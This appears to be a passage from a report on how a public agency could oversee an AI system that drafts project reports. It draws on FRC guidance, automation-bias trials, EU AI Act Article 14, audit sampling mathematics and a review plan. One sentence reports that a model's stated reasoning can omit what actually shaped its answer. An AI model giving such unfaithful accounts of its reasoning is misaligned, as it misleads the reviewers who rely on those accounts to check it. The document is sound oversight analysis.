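| Certification | Evaluating the tool and testing its outputs before staff rely on it | The audit unit runs test bundles through the whole pipeline |
| Staff education and governance | Training people and limiting how they may use the tool | Officers can't write their own prompts |
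| Human review and oversight | Checking final outputs, and approving steps along the way if the tool acts by itself | Officers check and sign the reports |

Certification applies to a tool in a particular use. If the agency certified its drafting system for project reports and then used it for grant decisions, it would need to certify the system again. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, edge cases, a wide variety of other cases, and cases that target known weaknesses.

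Strength in one category can reduce the need for another. If a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that they may review its outputs less extensively. If staff write their own prompts, central testing is weaker evidence of how the tool will perform for them, so they may need to review more. The FRC leaves the balance to professional judgement and gives no pass marks or sample sizes.

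The FRC says the tool could include the chain of thought that led to an output, with references to the information considered, to stop people from misinterpreting it. This suggestion is weaker than the FRC's others because a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, as the tests with planted hints showed. Including that reasoning could therefore make a misunderstanding worse, though the references would help a director.

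#### Why the auditor still reads the board minutes

The FRC works through an example in which an audit firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes. The auditor wants to find signs of risk, such as a dispute with a large customer.

The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages. It then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them, and combines the results. The model has instructions to cite a passage for everything it includes and to include any matter whose relevance is unclear. Specialists write the prompts, and the firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors.

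The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what she knows about the company or affects her assessment of risk. The imaginary firm considered a more complex tool that might have made this reading unnecessary, but decided that current models might not be consistent enough and that having the auditor read the minutes was the more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. Because she reads them, the firm can also certify a tool that makes some mistakes.

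In the FRC's other example, people review much less. A tool scores contracts for the risk that a company has recorded revenue wrongly, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. She also considers whether the overall result fits her knowledge of the company, and the tool refers low-confidence cases to her, but nobody checks each classification. The firm therefore depends much more on certification, and it has to estimate how many risky contracts the tool will miss.

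The agency's reports fall between these two cases. A director reads the page as a finished account of the project, so an error can affect a decision directly. But software has already set the label and printed most of the figures, and a person can check those at the source.

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, collects reactions to the guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, was disappointed by how little the FRC wrote about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for errors in it. The FRC mentions the problem in several places but never explains how to avoid it. This is a serious gap because the whole framework relies on reviewers noticing mistakes.

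### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Most of the recent experiments involve doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

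The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, they lowered scores there by about 28 points.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. The agency shouldn't expect a course on automation bias to solve the problem.

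Experience isn't enough to protect reviewers from an AI system's mistakes either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated, and no language model was involved.

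The experiment closest to the agency's work is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers made up the errors, modelling them on real mistakes by language models. Participants saw the table from the report next to each figure, so they had everything they needed to check it.

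They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for the wrong year. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. An officer may similarly notice "26%" where the ledger shows 62%, but miss that a cost doesn't count towards the approved budget. These participants were online workers, so trained officers might do better on definitions.

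The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The agency therefore needs to measure how many errors its own officers catch.

#### What reduces automation bias

One way to reduce over-reliance on the machine is to have people decide before they see its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this worked. The FRC suggests something similar for some tasks. For example, an auditor could think of possible risks herself before comparing them with the tool's list.

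People who decide on an answer before seeing a model's can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show how much that step helped.

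The sources had a large effect. When the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Still, a link beside a claim can make a reviewer too trusting. It helps only if she can easily tell whether the source supports the claim, which is much easier when the source is a ledger total than when it is a medical textbook.

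It isn't clear how much it matters whether officers see the AI's draft before or after forming their own view. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. An agency with little time could reasonably start by asking officers for a label and one main concern before showing them the draft.

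Warnings about particular cases may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The agency's automated judge could similarly mark doubtful claims in the draft, as long as officers understand that an unmarked claim may also be false.

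None of these trials tested planted errors or a second human reviewer as a remedy. Beck and colleagues came closest by showing some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how many later errors they caught. Seeing errors is probably not enough to make people more careful, though telling reviewers which errors they missed might work better. The agency should plant errors mainly to measure what share of them its officers catch.

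Like a second model, a second reviewer helps most if she misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, they catch 91% together. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, because both overlook the hard errors, they catch only 79% together. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first's notes, and preferably have different expertise, since an engineer and an accountant, for example, will probably overlook different things.

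An AI reviewer can miss errors that others catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best method found only a little over a third of the clinical notes with a missing fact. Officers should spend much of their time looking for what a draft leaves out, because software is bad at finding omissions. Officers will find it hard too, which is another reason to read the records before the draft.

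Beck and colleagues also found that people reported fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value. They wrongly rejected fewer correct figures too, so their accuracy stayed about the same. The agency cares more about missed errors, so an officer should be able to flag a claim with one click and leave the correction for later.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

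- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't require a person to check every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

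These duties don't apply yet and probably wouldn't cover the agency's reports, but the list is still a useful test of whether a signature means anything. An officer who has four minutes per report, or who needs her manager's permission to reject a draft, can't really override the system. Awareness of automation bias is a low requirement, given how the trained doctors performed.

### How many reports to sample

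The agency can estimate the error rate among reports that nobody reviews in depth by checking a random sample, but it first has to define an error. If one claim in a hundred is false, about 20 reports in a sample of 59 would contain at least one false claim. The agency might therefore count only serious errors, meaning a wrong label, or a false or missing fact that could change a director's decision.

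Suppose an auditor reviews $n$ randomly chosen reports and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. She can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

With $p$ at 5%, the smallest $n$ that works is 59, because $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. So 59 clean reviews support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. She needs 299 to support a rate below 1%.

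She has to fix the sample size in advance and report every sample she takes. If the true error rate is 5% and she draws ten separate samples of 59, she has about a 39% chance of getting at least one sample with no errors. If she finds one error in her 59 reports, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 7.8%.

#### When reviewers miss errors

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every serious error. If she catches only a share $d$ of them, a clean sample is easier to get, and the condition becomes:

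$$(1-dp)^n \le 0.05$$

At a detection rate of 70%, 59 clean reviews support only a limit of about 7%, and she needs 85 to get back to 5%. The table also includes the 31% that Beck and colleagues measured for errors of definition:

| Reviews without an error | Limit if she catches all errors | Limit at 70% | Limit at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% |
| 85 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
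| 299 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

To estimate the detection rate, the audit unit can plant known errors in copies of reports and mix them with the real ones, but it must keep those copies away from directors. If auditors catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 56% to 81%. If the true rate is 56%, 85 clean reviews would support a limit of 6.2%, instead of the 4.9% they would support at 70%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

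An auditor who reads only the agency's records has a detection rate of zero for some errors, such as the missing invoice. So for part of the sample, she has to ask the contractor what it has billed or visit the site.

#### Rare labels need their own sample

Suppose the agency's 6,000 reports include 4,800 labelled "on track", 780 "at risk", 240 "off track" and 180 "insufficient evidence". A random sample of 59 would contain two or three "off track" reports on average, and about 9% of such samples would contain none. Even a sample of 299 would contain only about 12. If the auditor found no serious errors in those 12 and missed none, she could say only that fewer than about 22% of "off track" reports have a serious error, which is a poor basis for decisions to withdraw money.

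She needs a separate sample for that label. The group's small size barely reduces the number she has to review. She would still need 52 of the 240 to support a limit of 5%, so the agency may as well review them all.

Reviewing every "off track" report will find projects wrongly given that label, but it will miss failing projects that the system labelled "on track". Missing a failing project is the more expensive mistake under the costs used to set the 30% threshold, so the agency also has to sample the 4,800 "on track" reports and examine the doubtful ones more closely.

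### A review plan for the agency

An officer still reads and signs every report. The plan determines how much she checks first and who else looks at it:

| Reports | Number a year | Review before issue | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off track | 240 | Full | Officer and a second officer |
| Insufficient evidence | 180 | Full, and a request for the missing record | Officer and a second officer |
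| At risk | 780 | Full | Officer |
| On track, with a warning sign | 600 | Full, with a specialist if needed | Officer, and the specialist if consulted |
| Other on track | 4,200 | Short | Officer |

In a full review, the officer reads the records and writes down the label she expects and the main concerns before opening the draft. She then checks each claim that software didn't print, checks the source of the largest sums, and looks for her concerns in the text. In a short review, she reads the latest inspection note, gives the label she expects, and then reads the page.

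An "on track" report moves to a full review if:

- the forecast risk is between 25% and 30%, just below the threshold for "at risk";
- the officer expected a different label;
- a draft failed an automated check and the new draft failed it too;
- the automated judge flagged a claim that the officer can't settle quickly;
- the records contain something important that has no field in the evidence contract.

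The note about the north abutment meets the last condition, so it should go to an engineer. An officer who disagrees with a label can hold the report but can't change the label alone. If an input is wrong, she has it corrected and the software applies the rules again. If the inputs are right and the label still seems misleading, the head of reporting decides whether to issue the page with a warning. The log should keep the officer's first answer, so that auditors can see how often people give up a correct view after reading the draft.

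Reviewers should state what they did when they sign, for example "I read the inspection notes and checked the ten claims that software didn't print." A second officer does her own review before seeing the first officer's, and signs for her own.

#### Retesting and withdrawing the system

Each quarter, the audit unit draws 85 reports at random from the 4,200 that had only a short review, and checks them in depth. If these checks catch 70% of serious errors, a quarter in which they find none supports a serious error rate below 5%. Four such quarters in a row, or 340 reports, support a rate below about 1.3%, provided the system hasn't changed during the year.

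The agency should decide beforehand what to do when a sample contains serious errors. After one or two, the audit unit finds the cause and checks other reports that could share it. After three or more, the head of reporting withdraws the system from unsupervised "on track" drafting, and every report gets a full review until the system passes its tests again. If 1% of these reports had a serious error, the sample would contain three or more in about 2% of quarters, compared with about 58% of quarters if the error rate were 5%. The three-error threshold would still miss some quarters with a high error rate, which is another reason to investigate the first error.

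The FRC lists reasons to certify a tool again: an update that materially changes its performance, a materially different use, observed problems, revised standards or policies, or the passage of time. The agency already retests each new model version. It should also retest new prompt templates and rule lists, and certify the whole system again at least once a year. The head of reporting signs the certificate after the audit unit reports the test results.

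The head of reporting should switch the model off the same day if it changes a label that software set, or if the agency can no longer save the model's drafts. The agency can still issue reports by having software print the label and the facts in a fixed template, without connecting prose. When the agency turns the model back on, a few offices can try it first while their officers also prepare reports the old way. The FRC describes a similar limited release for tools that a firm hasn't fully certified.

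### Whether review uses up the time saved

Critics can object that an AI draft saves no time if someone has to check all of it, and evidence from medicine gives them some support. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians didn't use the drafts much and nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

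Skipping human review would be worse. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In separate simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

The objection may well be right for a draft that a model writes freely. Suppose an officer takes 75 minutes to write a project report by hand. Checking 40 claims at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, and reading the records for omissions takes another 15. The agency would spend 9,500 hours a year checking reports that it could have written by hand in 7,500.

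The calculation changes if software prints 30 of the 40 claims. A full review then takes about 35 minutes, and a short one perhaps 10:

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 1,800 full reviews at 35 minutes | 1,050 |
| 4,200 short reviews at 10 minutes | 700 |
| 420 second signatures at 15 minutes | 105 |
| 340 audits at 95 minutes, including the printed claims | 538 |
| Total | 2,393 |

That would save about 5,100 hours, minus the time the agency spends maintaining and testing the software and following up on errors. These times are invented, so the agency should measure its own during a trial. Most of the saving comes from the evidence contract, since even a full review of all 6,000 reports would take only 3,500 hours at 35 minutes each.

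The saving also depends on the test results. If reviewers keep finding serious errors in the quarterly samples, the agency will have to go back to full reviews. It might still keep the drafting system, as the firm in the board-minutes example would, if the drafts help officers notice things they would otherwise miss. It would then have to justify the system by the quality of the reports, and test whether officers who use it find more.
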